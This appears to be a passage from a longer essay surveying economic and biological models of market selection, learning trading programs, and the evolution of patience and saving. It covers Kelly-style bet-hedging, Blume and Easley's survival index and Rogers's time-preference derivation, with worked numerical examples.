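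### When a mix of attitudes grows fastest

Biologists reached similar conclusions by counting offspring instead of money. According to *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited*, most of their models adapt Kelly's analysis of a horse race. A lineage spreads its members over several possible environments, much as a gambler spreads a bankroll over horses, so that no single environment can wipe it out. Richard Lewontin and Daniel Cohen showed in 1969 that a population grows at the arithmetic mean of the possible outcomes when its members face independent risks, and at the lower geometric mean when they share the same risk (Heller and Nehama 2023, *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion*).

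Heller and Nehama ask which attitudes to shared risk would make a population grow fastest if each individual must choose one option outright. In their example, the safe option gives everyone who takes it one offspring. The risky option gives everyone who takes it an average of either four offspring or a quarter of one, with equal probability. (Samuelson set Tom and Harriet the same gamble, with dollars in place of offspring.) If everyone chooses the safe option, the population stays constant. If everyone chooses the risky one, the long-run growth factor is also 1, because the geometric mean of 4 and 0.25 is 1. If half choose each option, the population grows by a factor of 2.5 in good generations and shrinks by a factor of 0.625 in bad ones, so its long-run growth factor is 1.25 per generation.

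If everyone in a population has the same attitude to risk, they all make the same choice, so the population cannot split like this. Logarithmic utility is the best single attitude, but a mix does better. In the best mix, the boldest individuals are risk-neutral and the most cautious share Harriet's attitude. Heller and Nehama simulated 10.7 million choices between a safe and a risky option, with the odds and payoffs drawn at random each time. With only logarithmic utility, a population's growth factor per generation was 2.1 percent below the theoretical optimum. The shortfall was 7.7 percent for a risk-neutral population, and only 0.14 percent for one whose risk aversion was spread evenly between risk neutrality and Harriet's level.

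The case for a mix of bolder and more cautious individuals assumes that they cannot divide their choices between options. An investor with logarithmic utility who can put half a fortune into each option gets the factor of 1.25 alone. Most financial wealth can be divided in this way, but a decision about which technology to build a factory around usually can't.

The mix of bold and cautious individuals must also be restored each generation. In Heller and Nehama's model, a single genotype does this by always producing both kinds in the same proportions, whichever has just done better. If boldness and caution instead passed separately from parent to child, the bold line and the cautious line would each have a long-run growth factor of 1, and so would the whole population. The genotype's economic counterpart would be a parent company that runs bold and cautious subsidiaries and moves capital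 between them after every good or bad year. The parent would outgrow rivals with a single attitude to risk, but it would lose this advantage if its subsidiaries kept their own profits.

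## Whether markets select the firms and investors that grow fastest (1950 to 2025)

Whether firms keep their own profits also matters in an older debate about who survives competition. According to the *market selection hypothesis*, competition moves wealth towards the firms and investors that make the best decisions, even if they don't know why those decisions work. If so, an owner who reinvests heavily may still lose share of wealth to rivals who reinvest less but invest more skilfully.

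### Profit as a filter

Economists first used the argument to defend their textbooks against critics who said that managers lack the information to maximize profit. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, agreed with the critics and added that "maximize profit" doesn't tell a manager what to do when the future is uncertain, because each action could lead to a range of profits. But Alchian thought economists didn't need to assume that managers maximize profit, because firms that actually make profits stay in business and those that make losses disappear, whatever their managers intended.

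Suppose thousands of travellers leave Chicago on randomly chosen roads, and only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road has them can predict where the traffic will be, even though no traveller planned around fuel. Markets can similarly select firms that succeeded by chance. Firms need only do better than their actual rivals, so even a market full of badly run firms has some profitable ones.

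Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel to show that a firm that has lasted a century may have been lucky rather than skilled. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the winner of the first toss loses the lead. By Alchian's figures, about a hundred pairs are still playing after ten years and, if the players leave the game to their heirs, about a dozen after a thousand years.

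Milton Friedman gave the argument its best-known form in 1953. He argued that a business which happens to behave as if it maximized its returns "will prosper and acquire resources with which to expand", while other businesses shrink unless outsiders keep putting money in. He concluded that economists could reasonably assume that firms maximize profit. Tjalling Koopmans replied in 1957 that if selection justifies this assumption, economists should model selection directly, because it leads to profit maximization only in certain circumstances.

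### Growth from retained earnings

Sidney Winter, at first alone and later with Richard Nelson, proposed that firms grow by reinvesting their profits, so the most profitable firms have the most to reinvest and come to dominate the market. Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, examined this claim in a model where each capitalist owns one firm and can neither borrow nor sell shares. Each year the capitalist divides the firm's revenue between consumption and inputs for next year's production.

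How much of the revenue the capitalist reinvests depends on a *discount factor* $\beta$, the value of enjoyment next year relative to the same enjoyment now. A discount factor of 0.95 corresponds to a discount rate of about 5 percent. With logarithmic utility, the capitalist puts the fraction $\beta$ of revenue back into the firm. If each pound invested brings in $R$ pounds of revenue, the firm's capital is multiplied by $\beta R$ each year.

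A less profitable firm can therefore outgrow a more profitable one. Suppose one firm earns 12 percent and its owner has a discount factor of 0.95. Capital of 100 becomes 112, and the owner reinvests 106.40. A second firm earns 10 percent, but its owner has a discount factor of 0.99 and reinvests 108.90 of the 110. If the firms start with equal capital and these returns last, the less profitable one has 90 percent of their combined capital after about 95 years. Blume and Easley prove that profit maximizers drive out otherwise similar firms when owners are equally patient, but an owner's greater patience can make up for a firm's failure to maximize profit.

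Returns also depend on which firms survive. If two firms each make a good that no other firm makes, neither can disappear, because the price of its good would rise without limit as its output shrank.

Even with equally patient owners, growth from retained earnings can eliminate the most efficient firms. In one of Blume and Easley's examples, two specialist firms each make mostly one of two goods, and two generalist firms make more balanced mixtures. Together, the specialists could make more of both goods than the generalists from the same inputs. But people want to use the goods together, so when one specialist grows too large, the price of its main product collapses and it makes a loss. The other specialist expands, and the next year their positions reverse. If the goods are poor enough substitutes, these swings drive both specialists out of business. A specialist that enters later fails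 even if it starts with a third of all the capital. The specialists would win if they merged, for much the same reason that the parent company with bold and cautious subsidiaries outgrew its rivals.

Risk gives firms a further reason to retain their earnings. *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* (Dutta and Radner, 1999) showed that an entrepreneur who maximizes the expected discounted sum of dividends is certain to fail in finite time. Money paid to shareholders can't cover later losses, and a run of losses eventually exhausts a limited reserve. Other policies give a firm some chance of surviving forever. If new firms' policies vary enough, then after a long time almost none of the survivors will have been maximizing profits in this sense. These results are all theoretical and don't establish how closely the growth of actual firms follows their profits.

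### Growth from outside capital

A firm that pays out all its profits can still grow if investors fund it. Suppose a firm with capital of 100 earns 20, pays all 20 as dividends and then sells new shares for 30. Its capital is now 130, more than the 119 held by the firm in the earlier example, which retained 95 percent of its profit. But the original shareholders own only 77 percent of it. The rest belongs to the new investors, who saved the 30 instead of consuming it.

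In the version of Blume and Easley's model with a capital market, selection acts on investors. If every investor forecasts correctly, badly run firms never open, so there are no badly run firms for selection to remove. If investors disagree, a firm lasts as long as the people who believe in it have money, and unprofitable firms can survive by repeatedly raising outside funds.

Investors who believe in bad firms can stay in the market indefinitely. In an example by Blume and Easley, a sensible investor always expects the prices that would hold if everyone were rational, while a second investor always puts 87.5 percent of savings into one good firm and the rest into a firm that nobody should fund. The sensible investor ends up with all the wealth only by starting with more than 99.9 percent of it. Otherwise, the sensible investor's share keeps moving between about 38 and 71 percent, because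 forecasts that would be right in a rational market are wrong in this one. Blume and Easley chose the sensible investor's allocation rule to produce this outcome, and they note that under other rules of the same kind the sensible investor wins from any starting point, so the example doesn't show that selection usually fails.

### Investors who follow fixed rules

Paul Cootner applied the selection argument to the stock market in 1964. He reasoned that traders who forecast prices better than average would grow richer, so their forecasts would have more influence on prices, which would move closer to true values. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) surveys the attempts to prove this, which began with Blume and Easley's 1992 paper on investors who follow fixed rules.

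In this setting, one of several possible states of the world occurs each period, and for every state there is a security that pays £1 if that state occurs and nothing otherwise. Economists call such markets *complete*, because people can trade every risk separately. Suppose trader $i$ saves the fraction $\delta_i$ of wealth each period and puts the fraction $\alpha_{is}$ of those savings into the security for state $s$, whose price is $q_s$. If state $s$ occurs, the trader's wealth becomes

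$$w_{i,t+1} = \frac{\delta_i\,\alpha_{is}}{q_s}\, w_{i,t}$$

The traders' own bets set these prices, but everyone pays the same ones, so prices drop out when one trader's wealth is divided by another's. If state $s$ has true probability $p_s$, the long-run growth gap between traders A and B is

$$\ln\delta_A - \ln\delta_B + I_B - I_A, \qquad I_i = \sum_s p_s \ln\frac{p_s}{\alpha_{is}}$$

The quantity $I_i$ is the *relative entropy* of the true probabilities with respect to the trader's portfolio. It is zero when the trader divides savings between the securities in proportion to the true probabilities, as a Kelly investor who knew them would, and positive otherwise. A trader who divides savings this way and also saves the largest fraction of wealth eventually owns everything. Rational traders with other preferences can lose to someone who follows this rule out of habit.

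Take two traders with equal wealth and equal saving rates who bet on a fair coin. The accurate trader puts half of the savings on heads and half on tails. The mistaken trader believes that heads has a 60 percent chance, and so puts 60 percent on heads and 40 percent on tails. A security that pays £1 on heads costs 55 pence, because its price is the wealth-weighted average of their beliefs. After heads, the mistaken trader's share of total wealth grows by 9 percent and the accurate trader's falls by 9 percent. After tails, the accurate trader's share grows by 11 percent and the mistaken trader's falls by 11 percent. Since heads and tails are equally likely, the log of the ratio of the accurate trader's wealth to the mistaken trader's rises by an average of 0.0204 per toss.

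### Patience and accuracy in one index

Fixed saving rates leave open how much people would choose to save. Alvaro Sandroni in 2000, and Blume and Easley in 2006, let traders choose both their saving and their portfolios. In market-selection theory, an owner *survives* by holding a wealth share that does not fall to zero in the long run. In an economy with complete markets, where total output neither grows nor shrinks without limit, survival depends on the index

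$$s_i = \ln\beta_i - I_i$$

where $I_i$ now measures the error in the trader's beliefs. Any trader whose index is below the highest one in the market vanishes.

A trader's attitude to risk does not appear in the index. The reason is that traders who can exchange every risk keep trading until their marginal utilities satisfy

$$\frac{u_A'(c_A)}{u_B'(c_B)} = k\left(\frac{\beta_B}{\beta_A}\right)^{t}\frac{P_B}{P_A}$$

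Here $c_A$ and $c_B$ are consumption in period $t$, $P_A$ and $P_B$ are the probabilities the two traders had assigned to everything that has happened so far, and $k$ is a constant. If the traders are equally patient and hold the same beliefs, the right-hand side never changes, so neither can drift towards zero consumption while the other prospers, even if one is much bolder. The result differs from the contest between Tom and the Kelly investor because those two consumed the same fraction of their wealth, whereas these traders choose how much to save and adjust it to their portfolios.

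The index puts patience and accuracy on the same scale. A trader who believes that a fair coin has a 60 percent chance of landing heads loses

$$\tfrac12\ln\frac{0.5}{0.6}+\tfrac12\ln\frac{0.5}{0.4} = 0.0204$$

per toss. A discount factor of 0.97 against a rival's 0.99 costs $\ln 0.99 - \ln 0.97$, which is also 0.0204. So a patient trader with this mistaken belief and an accurate trader with a discount factor of 0.97 are practically tied. If the patient trader instead believes 59 percent, the accurate one eventually vanishes.

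| Believed chance of heads (fair coin) | Cost per toss | Discount factor of an accurate rival who would tie with a mistaken trader at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.0002 | 0.990 |
| 55% | 0.0050 | 0.985 |
| 60% | 0.0204 | 0.970 |
| 70% | 0.0872 | 0.907 |
| 80% | 0.2231 | 0.792 |

When an investor slightly misjudges the coin's odds, the damage grows with the square of the error, so small errors do very little damage. Lowering the discount factor from 0.990 to 0.989 does as much damage as misjudging the odds by more than two percentage points.

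Accuracy can easily matter more than patience in fast markets with many independent bets. Suppose 0.97 and 0.99 are annual discount factors and the traders bet on a fresh coin 250 times a year. The difference in patience is worth only 0.00008 per bet, and the more patient trader loses that advantage by misjudging the probability of heads by about 0.64 percentage points.

If several traders tie for the highest index, their shares of wealth may never settle. Suppose two equally patient traders with logarithmic utility bet on a fair coin. One thinks the chance of heads is 60 percent and the other thinks it is 40 percent. Their errors are the same size, so only luck changes the ratio of their wealth, and nearly all the wealth will pass back and forth between them forever.

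In a short mailing-list post, *Evolution of Beliefs and Preferences*, Hanson (2003) took Blume and Easley's result to suggest that if selection determines our descendants' beliefs and preferences, those descendants will not discount future consumption and will be Bayesians, revising probabilities by Bayes' rule as evidence arrives. The theorem is narrower, since it picks out the highest index only among traders already in the market and assumes that each of them discounts the future at least a little. Hanson's conclusion also requires more patient types to keep appearing and to pass on their patience.

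### Can careless traders survive as a group?

A traditional objection concerns "noise traders", who mistake meaningless information for news. Bradford DeLong, Andrei Shleifer, Lawrence Summers and Robert Waldmann suggested in 1991 that most of them would do badly, but a lucky few would grow rich enough to raise the whole group's share of wealth. Blume and Easley think this misuses the law of large numbers. With infinitely many noise traders, a lucky one always remains, as with the million gamblers who each staked everything and kept their own winnings. In any finite group, each trader's share eventually falls towards zero and so does the group's, though this may take longer in a larger group.

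### Where the result fails or changes

The index applies only if people can bet against each other's mistakes. Blume and Easley give an example with a single asset that doubles its holders' money every period. An accurate trader expects this, while an optimist always expects the money to triple. Given their preferences, the accurate trader saves a quarter of wealth each period and the optimist saves three eighths. Both earn the same return, so the optimist gets ahead by reinvesting more. If they start with equal wealth, the accurate trader has 2.5 percent of their combined wealth after nine periods. A security that paid off only if the money tripled would let the accurate trader bet against the optimist, and the accurate trader would get ahead instead.

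Whether optimism raises saving depends on $\gamma$, which is again reluctance to let consumption vary over time. These two traders have $\gamma = 0.5$, so the optimist saves more. With $\gamma$ above 1, expecting a higher return would make the optimist save less and lose. When markets are incomplete, a mistaken belief helps its holder if it happens to raise saving.

Beliefs can also affect what happens. In *Market Selection with an Endogenous State*, Norman (2020) considers two consumers and two possible states. Each consumer expects a different state to occur 60 percent of the time, and whichever state the market as a whole considers more likely has a 60 percent chance of occurring. The richer consumer's belief therefore tends to come true, which makes that consumer richer still. Whoever gets ahead early will probably take over, but if the other consumer had got ahead instead, the other's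 belief would have been right.

Growth changes the index itself. If total consumption grows at the rate $g$ and traders have constant $\gamma$, Blume and Easley's calculation gives, apart from a constant that is the same for everyone,

$$\hat{s}_i = \ln\beta_i - I_i - \gamma_i\, g$$

According to Muraviev (2012), in *Market Selection with Learning and Catching Up with the Joneses*, Hongjun Yan found that only one trader survives in a growing economy. Other things equal, the survivor is the trader with the lowest $\gamma$. Economists often call $\gamma$ risk aversion, but Blume and Easley point out that the same result would hold without any risk. People with a high $\gamma$ expect to be richer later and want to enjoy some of that wealth now, so they save less. In a shrinking economy, they would save more and have the advantage.

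Suppose consumption grows at 3 percent a year and two traders with accurate beliefs both have a discount factor of 0.99, but one has $\gamma = 1$ and the other $\gamma = 3$. The trader with $\gamma = 1$ has an advantage of 0.06 a year. This would offset having a discount factor as low as 0.932, or believing once a year that a fair coin has a 67 percent chance of landing heads. If growth were 20 percent a year, a difference in $\gamma$ of only 0.1 would matter about as much as the difference between discount factors of 0.97 and 0.99.

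As in the running example, the losing trader still gets richer. Once the trader with $\gamma = 1$ owns nearly everything, the other trader's consumption grows by about 1 percent a year.

In Muraviev's model, traders judge their consumption against a general standard of living that rises with the economy. Among traders who differ only in how much they care about keeping up with that standard, and whose $\gamma$ is above 1, the one who cares most survives, because the prospect of a higher standard later is a reason to save now. Muraviev also finds that a trader who dismisses a useful public signal as noise may outlast one who trusts it too much.

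In all these models, the single number $\gamma$ measures both a dislike of risk and a dislike of consumption that changes over time. *Recursive preferences* allow the two to differ, so a person can be cautious about gambles but quite willing to postpone consumption. Norman lists exceptions to market selection and cites a 2020 paper by Jaroslav Borovička for the result that traders with different beliefs can survive together under such preferences. A trader who is as patient as the others and has more accurate beliefs is then no longer guaranteed to end up with all the wealth.

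### Portfolios that survive against any rival

Evolutionary finance, a related line of research, models markets without specifying investors' preferences. Investors may copy each other, follow rules of thumb or optimize, and researchers look for a strategy that survives whatever the others do. In *Survival investment strategies in a continuous-time market model with competition*, Zhitlukhin (2019) calls a strategy "survival" if its user's share of total wealth always stays above some positive level, whichever strategies rivals use.

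In the discrete-time version of the model, investors put money into several assets, and each asset's payoff is divided among them in proportion to what they put in. The survival strategy is roughly to split money across assets in proportion to their expected shares of the total payoff. If one asset yields three quarters of the total payoff on average and another yields a quarter, the investor puts 75 percent of their money in the first and 25 percent in the second. If rivals crowd into the first asset, each pound there earns less, and the investor's stake in the second earns more. Zhitlukhin proves that all survival strategies become nearly identical in the long run. An investor who follows such a strategy ends up with all the wealth if their rivals' combined portfolio stays sufficiently different from it.

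An investor can follow the survival strategy without knowing what the others are doing, which makes it more practical than a strategy that requires correct forecasts of everyone's behaviour. But Zhitlukhin assumes that all investors put the same fraction of their wealth into assets each period, so the theorem does not guarantee that the strategy will work for an investor who consumes more than the rest. In Blume and Easley's 1992 setting, where saving rates can differ, an investor with a perfect portfolio loses to one with a slightly worse portfolio and a sufficiently higher saving rate.

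### Investors that learn

Investors have to learn the odds, and automated programs now do much of the trading on stock exchanges. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) compares two kinds of learning program to see which ends up with the wealth. A Bayesian learner assigns weights to a list of possible odds and revises them by Bayes' rule. A no-regret learner, the usual design in computer science, adjusts its portfolio according to how well its past choices have performed, and may need no assumption about what generates the outcomes.

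Its *regret* after $T$ rounds is the amount by which its log wealth falls short of what the best fixed portfolio, chosen with hindsight, would have earned. Regret translates directly into relative wealth:

$$\ln\frac{W_A(T)}{W_B(T)} = R_B(T) - R_A(T) + \ln\frac{W_A(0)}{W_B(0)}$$

An investor therefore survives only if its regret never exceeds any rival's by more than a fixed amount. Computer scientists usually count a learner as successful if its regret per round falls to zero, but Easley and colleagues show that such a learner can still lose everything. Their Bayesian with the true odds on its list has a limited disadvantage. If it initially gave those odds a weight of 1 percent, its wealth never falls below 1 percent of what an investor who started with the same wealth and knew the odds would have. A typical no-regret learner's regret grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, which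 is very slow but has no limit. If regret grows as half that logarithm, the learner's wealth relative to the informed investor's falls by a factor of ten each time the number of rounds rises a hundredfold.

A Bayesian that doesn't consider the true odds does much worse. It settles on the closest candidate and loses by the error every round, so its regret grows in proportion to time and any no-regret learner eventually drives it out of the market. Easley and colleagues simulated a market in which one outcome had a 70 percent chance. The Bayesian considered chances of 80, 90 and 30 percent, and the no-regret learner considered 70, 90 and 30 percent. The Bayesian learned quickly, and during the first 10,000 rounds it held half the wealth about half the time. In the second half of a million-round run, the no-regret learner held almost everything. The comparison is a little unfair because only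 the no-regret learner had the true odds among its options, but it shows how long a fast learner can stay ahead without them.

Tiny errors in applying Bayes' rule can do similar damage even when they average out to zero, because they stop the program's beliefs from settling. A single change in the true odds can also ruin a Bayesian program, because it may by then have given the new odds almost no weight. Easley and colleagues propose two remedies. The first keeps a small, slowly shrinking minimum weight on every candidate, so that the program can recover after a change. The second runs a no-regret learner in the background and switches to it permanently if the Bayesian program falls too far behind.

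All of these programs reinvest their entire wealth every round, so the paper isolates the effect of learning. Differences in reinvestment would usually matter more than differences in learning speed, because they widen the gap in cumulative growth by the same amount every round, while the total loss from slow learning grows only logarithmically. A slow learner that reinvests 99 percent of its wealth each round would overtake a perfectly informed investor that reinvests 98 percent within a few hundred rounds. But the extra reinvestment adds only about 0.01 to growth per round. A program that permanently misjudged a fair coin by more than about seven percentage points would lose more than that, and its share of wealth would shrink toward zero despite its higher reinvestment.

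## Evolutionary models of patience and saving (1990 to 2021)

In the models described so far, selection moves wealth between owners whose saving habits do not spread. But children take on their parents' habits, and people copy their neighbours. Economists and biologists have modelled both processes, and the saving rate that becomes most common depends on what makes a habit spread.

### Saving that produces the most descendants

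Hansson and Stuart (1990), in *Malthusian Selection of Preferences*, asked which attitudes to work, saving and consumption natural selection would leave in a population with limited resources. In their model, families pass on their preferences, and consumption matters only because it helps people raise children, so families that consume more grow faster. A family that spends part of its harvest on things that don't help births or survival has less left for its children, so it becomes a smaller share of the population.

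The fittest families multiply until resources per head are so scarce that they can only replace themselves. Less fit families then fail to replace themselves and die out. In equilibrium, the population is the largest the environment can sustain, and all survivors have the preferences that produce the most descendants.

These preferences favour saving, but only up to a point. Suppose each family works its own farm and its numbers stay constant. Output per head is the square root of capital per head, and 5 percent of capital wears out each year. In the long run, a family's saving rate determines what it owns and consumes:

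| Share of output saved | Long-run capital per head | Long-run consumption per head |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 100 | 5 |
| 90% | 324 | 1.8 |

The family that saves 90 percent owns the most capital, but it uses 16.2 of its 18 units of output to replace worn-out equipment. Saving half, the *golden rule* rate, gives the highest consumption that every generation can enjoy. Hansson and Stuart found that selection favours this rate. A family could consume its capital and raise more children for one generation, but its descendants would then raise fewer.

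Families that follow the golden rule give equal weight to every generation's enjoyment per head. They discount future goods only because a larger generation will share them, so their discount rate equals the population growth rate. This gives a value for the most patient household's discount rate, which Becker's theorem leaves open.

Collins (2013), in *Natural selection and saving*, reports that Hansson and Stuart used European population growth since 1500 to estimate the rate at between zero and a few percent a year. Collins points out that the upper figure assumes preferences can evolve within a few centuries, and that Western countries save well below the golden-rule level.

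### Half a parent's genes

Hansson and Stuart assumed that children are genetically identical to their parents. The anthropologist Alan Rogers instead assumed sexual reproduction in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection* (1994). He considered a mother who can either consume something now or invest it for her daughter, who will receive the proceeds when she reaches her mother's current age. The daughter will then have as many childbearing years ahead of her as her mother has now, and Rogers assumed that she will be just as rich. A given amount of food would therefore help the daughter's reproduction as much as it would help the mother's now.

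Now suppose a rare gene makes mothers invest in this way. The father probably lacks it, so the daughter carries it with probability one half. If the mother gives up one unit and the daughter receives $R$ units $T$ years later, while the population grows at rate $p$, the gene breaks even when

$$\tfrac12\, R\, e^{-pT} = 1$$

The factor $e^{-pT}$ appears because one more birth is a smaller fraction of a larger population. If the investment earns interest at rate $i$, then $R = e^{iT}$, and solving for $i$ gives

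$$i = \frac{\ln 2}{T} + p$$

Genes for saving more would spread at any higher interest rate, and genes for saving less would spread at any lower one. With a constant population, selection therefore produces mothers who value two units for a daughter as much as one unit for themselves. A grandchild carries the gene with probability one quarter but is two generations away, so the yearly rate is the same. Rogers took $T$ to be 28.9 years, the average age of mothers at childbirth in Taiwan in 1906, which gives a rate of 2.4 percent a year. He rounded this to 2 percent and thought it agreed well with long-term real interest rates.

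### Ageing and the risk of death

Rogers also found that ageing makes people impatient. As a woman gets older, she has fewer births ahead of her, so anything that helps her survive adds fewer children. Using birth records from nineteenth-century Utah, Rogers calculated that a 20-year-old woman should discount a benefit to survival by 5.9 percent a year if it is five years away, but by an average of 3.2 percent a year if it is 20 years away, when she will probably have children who can use it. For delays of more than 50 years, the rate is about 2 percent at every age.

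*The Evolutionary Basis of Time Preference* (Robson, Szentes and Iantchev, 2012) gives a simpler explanation that leaves out sexual reproduction. A creature divides its food between having offspring this year and having them next year. It survives to next year with probability $q$, and the population grows by a factor $\lambda$ each year. An offspring next year is then worth $q/\lambda$ of an offspring now, so the creature should discount at the death rate plus the rate of population growth.

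For most of human evolution, the population hardly grew, and hunter-gatherers' death rates ranged from about 1 percent a year at age 10 to 4 percent at age 60. Collins reports in *Evolution of time preference by natural selection* that measured discount rates are typically above 10 percent a year. Rogers's factor of one half seemed to explain part of the gap between these death rates and discount rates, but Robson and colleagues found that sexual reproduction may well make people more patient. Because a child carries only half of each parent's genes, adults put more resources into their own survival, and a longer life gives them more reason to wait. Robson and colleagues suggest instead that young adults are impatient because they expect to have more resources later.

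Robson and Samuelson's *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty* (2008) identified shared risk as another source of impatience. Suppose that each year there is an equal chance that everyone survives or that half the population dies, regardless of age. The average death rate is 25 percent, but over many years the population shrinks as if 29 percent died every year, because losses multiply as they did for Kelly's gambler. Selection favours discounting at the higher rate.

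Rogers's 2 percent has not held up. In a comment on his paper, Robson and Szentes (2008) pointed out that mothers give birth at different ages. A mother aged 20 who saves for her newborn daughter's twentieth birthday would need 3.5 percent interest a year to double her investment, while a mother aged 30 who saves for her newborn daughter's thirtieth birthday would need only 2.3 percent. No single interest rate can make both break even, so most of these gifts won't follow Rogers's formula.

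Rogers had also valued all children equally, although a child who receives a gift has better prospects than one who doesn't. In Robson and Szentes's example, this mistake leads to too little saving. They accepted Rogers's basic method of deriving preferences from reproduction, but concluded that his predicted interest rate does not follow from it.

### Agents that copy themselves exactly

If an agent copies itself exactly, the copy is certain to share its disposition to save. The probability of one half in Rogers's formula becomes one, and the term $\ln 2/T$ disappears. Robson and colleagues' asexual model leads to the same conclusion, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the disputed parts of Rogers's model. Such an agent discounts only for population growth and for the risk that the intended recipient won't survive to use the resources. With a constant population and no deaths, it would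 not discount at all. In *Evolved Preferences*, Hanson (1997) expected this longer time horizon of asexual reproduction to prevail.

In a fast-growing population, however, selection favours impatience in exact copiers. If the number of copies grows by 20 percent a year, a copy made today becomes 1.2 copies by next year, so selection favours delaying a copy only if the resources it would have used grow by more than 20 percent in the meantime.

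Imperfect copying also reintroduces discounting. Suppose each new copy has a 99 percent chance of keeping its parent's disposition. By Rogers's reasoning, an agent whose line passes through a new copy every month should discount by about 12 percent a year, five times Rogers's rate for humans. The rate is higher because copying errors accumulate over many more generations in the same time, even though each copy is far more faithful to its parent than a human child is.

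### Patient families and seven centuries of interest rates

If patient people leave more descendants, average patience should rise and interest rates should fall. In *Selection, Patience, and the Interest Rate*, a University of Glasgow working paper, Stefanski and Trew (2023) cite estimates that the global real interest rate fell from 11 or 12 percent in the fourteenth century to 2 or 3 percent today. Faster economic growth since 1800 should have raised the rate, because people who expect to be richer later have less reason to save.

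Their explanation requires patience to vary between people, to run in families and to go with having more children. Experiments and surveys show that patience varies, and studies of Danish and Bangladeshi families support the idea that it runs in families. For the link with having children, they used a German survey in which people rated their own patience from 0 to 10. Those who gave higher ratings had more children, after allowing for age, income and other differences.

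In the model, children are partly a form of saving. Parents enjoy having a larger family now, but they also care about how their children will live, and patient parents give this more weight. Each child inherits its parents' discount factor exactly. If $N_A$ and $N_B$ are the sizes of two families and $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are their discount factors over a 25-year generation, then after $t$ generations

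$$\frac{N_A(t)}{N_B(t)} = \frac{N_A(0)}{N_B(0)}\left(\frac{\beta_A}{\beta_B}\right)^{t}$$

This has the same form as the wealth-share equation, with people in place of wealth. The most patient family eventually makes up nearly the whole population.

Nobody measured patience in 1300, so Stefanski and Trew inferred it from modern data. They took the present spread of patience from experiments with Danes and a global survey, set its average level to match returns on shares, and used the equation to calculate the distribution 28 generations earlier. They assumed a beta distribution, which belongs to a family of bell-like curves, because types that were common in 1300 may be too rare to find today. Their settings imply that the average discount rate fell from about 14 percent a year in 1300 to about 6 percent in 2000.

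They then compared each version of the model with one in which everyone is equally patient. They estimate that the actual interest rate fell by nearly 11 percentage points.

| Version of the model | Change in the interest rate with selection | Change without selection |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, with a fixed stock of land | −9 points | less than 2 points down |
| With investment and historical growth | more than 6 points down | more than 2 points up |
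| The same, with longer lives also making parents more patient | −8 points | −0.6 points |

The share of the historical fall in the interest rate that selection explains depends on how the fall is measured. Selection accounts for 97 to 116 percent of the 6.8-point fall between the first and last observations, 59 to 69 percent of the fall in the trend over the whole period, and 53 to 69 percent of the fall between the highest and lowest rates. The published version, *Selection, patience, and the interest rate* (2024), calls selection alone the key to the decline, which is hard to reconcile with the two lower estimates.

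The result also depends on a strong link between patience and family size. By the equation above, a family with a discount rate of 6 percent a year leaves 26 percent more descendants per generation than one with a rate of 7 percent. After 700 years, it outnumbers the other about 700 to one. The German survey supports the direction of this link but not necessarily its strength. English wills from 1585 to 1638 are better evidence of its strength. They show that richer men left more surviving children, and Stefanski and Trew's model comes close to the observed numbers of children for bequests of up to five times the median.

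Stefanski and Trew also consider imperfect inheritance of patience. If children are equally likely to be a little more or a little less patient than their parents, selection speeds up, because the more patient children start families that grow, while the less patient ones leave few descendants. Only a strong pull back towards the average would cancel the effect. In Andolfatto and Redekop's model, heirs draw a new discount rate at random, which is an extreme case of such a pull. No one has yet measured how strong the pull is in real families.

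### Copying the neighbour who consumes most

People can also copy their neighbours' saving habits, so a habit can spread without its holders having more children or growing richer. Asano, Kolb and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Inequality and Endogenous Dynamics in a Simple Behavioral Macroeconomic Model*, simulated 100 households that earn wages and own capital. At random times, each household copies the saving rate of whichever neighbour consumes most, with a small error. Asano, Kolb and colleagues chose this rule partly because neighbours can see consumption more easily than wealth.

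The outcome depends on $\tau$, the average time between updates. A household that stops saving can immediately consume more, and its capital takes years to run down. If others copy it during those years, saving collapses and everyone becomes poor. If they look less often, the household they copy has usually kept the same saving rate for long enough to feel its effects. Asano and colleagues derive an approximate formula for the saving rate that results, where $\delta$ is the fraction of capital that wears out each year:

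$$s^*(\tau) = \frac{1-e^{-\delta\tau/2}}{2-e^{-\delta\tau/2}}$$

In their economy, half of output goes to capital and $\delta$ is 5 percent, so the golden rule is again to save half.

| Average years between updates | Share of income saved | Discount rate at which a planner would save as much |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 99% |
| 10 | 18% | 8.8% |
| 50 | 42% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 48% | 0.2% |

None of these households plans ahead. They come to act as if they were patient only because they rarely reconsider.

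When households go more than about 250 years between updates, average saving stays within 1 percent of the golden rule, but households split into two groups. The rich save up to about 90 percent of their income and the poor around 5 percent. When most households are poor, capital is scarce and earns a high return, so the rich savers consume most and others copy them. As more households save, the return falls, and people who save 90 percent of their income have little left to consume. Then one rich household copies a low saver and sharply increases its consumption. Its neighbours copy it because it now consumes the most, until most of them have run down their capital and the cycle starts again.

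It is unrealistic for a household to reconsider its saving only every 250 years, but this threshold comes from a simulation in which all 100 households can see each other, and it falls as networks grow. Asano and colleagues find that in a very large network, the economy is always in the cyclical state. They offer the model as a demonstration of what imitation can do. Its inequality differs from that in Becker's steady state because the same household is sometimes rich and sometimes poor.

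### Wealth, offspring or visible consumption

Which of the three farming families wins depends on what selection acts on. The family that saves 90 percent owns the most, while the golden-rule family, which saves half, raises the most children. If all three had started with 100 units of capital per head and their neighbours copied the biggest spender after a year, the neighbours would copy the family that saves 5 percent, because it at first consumes 9.5 units per head, compared with 5 for the golden-rule family.

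The models also differ in what happens to those who lose out. In Ramsey's economy, the impatient remain as a poor class. When selection acts through offspring, the impatient die out, and in the 2021 version of Stefanski and Trew's model, wealth inequality falls as the population becomes more alike. When selection acts through imitation, those who fall behind can copy the winners' habits and recover, so differences in reinvestment may not last long enough for one owner to take over.

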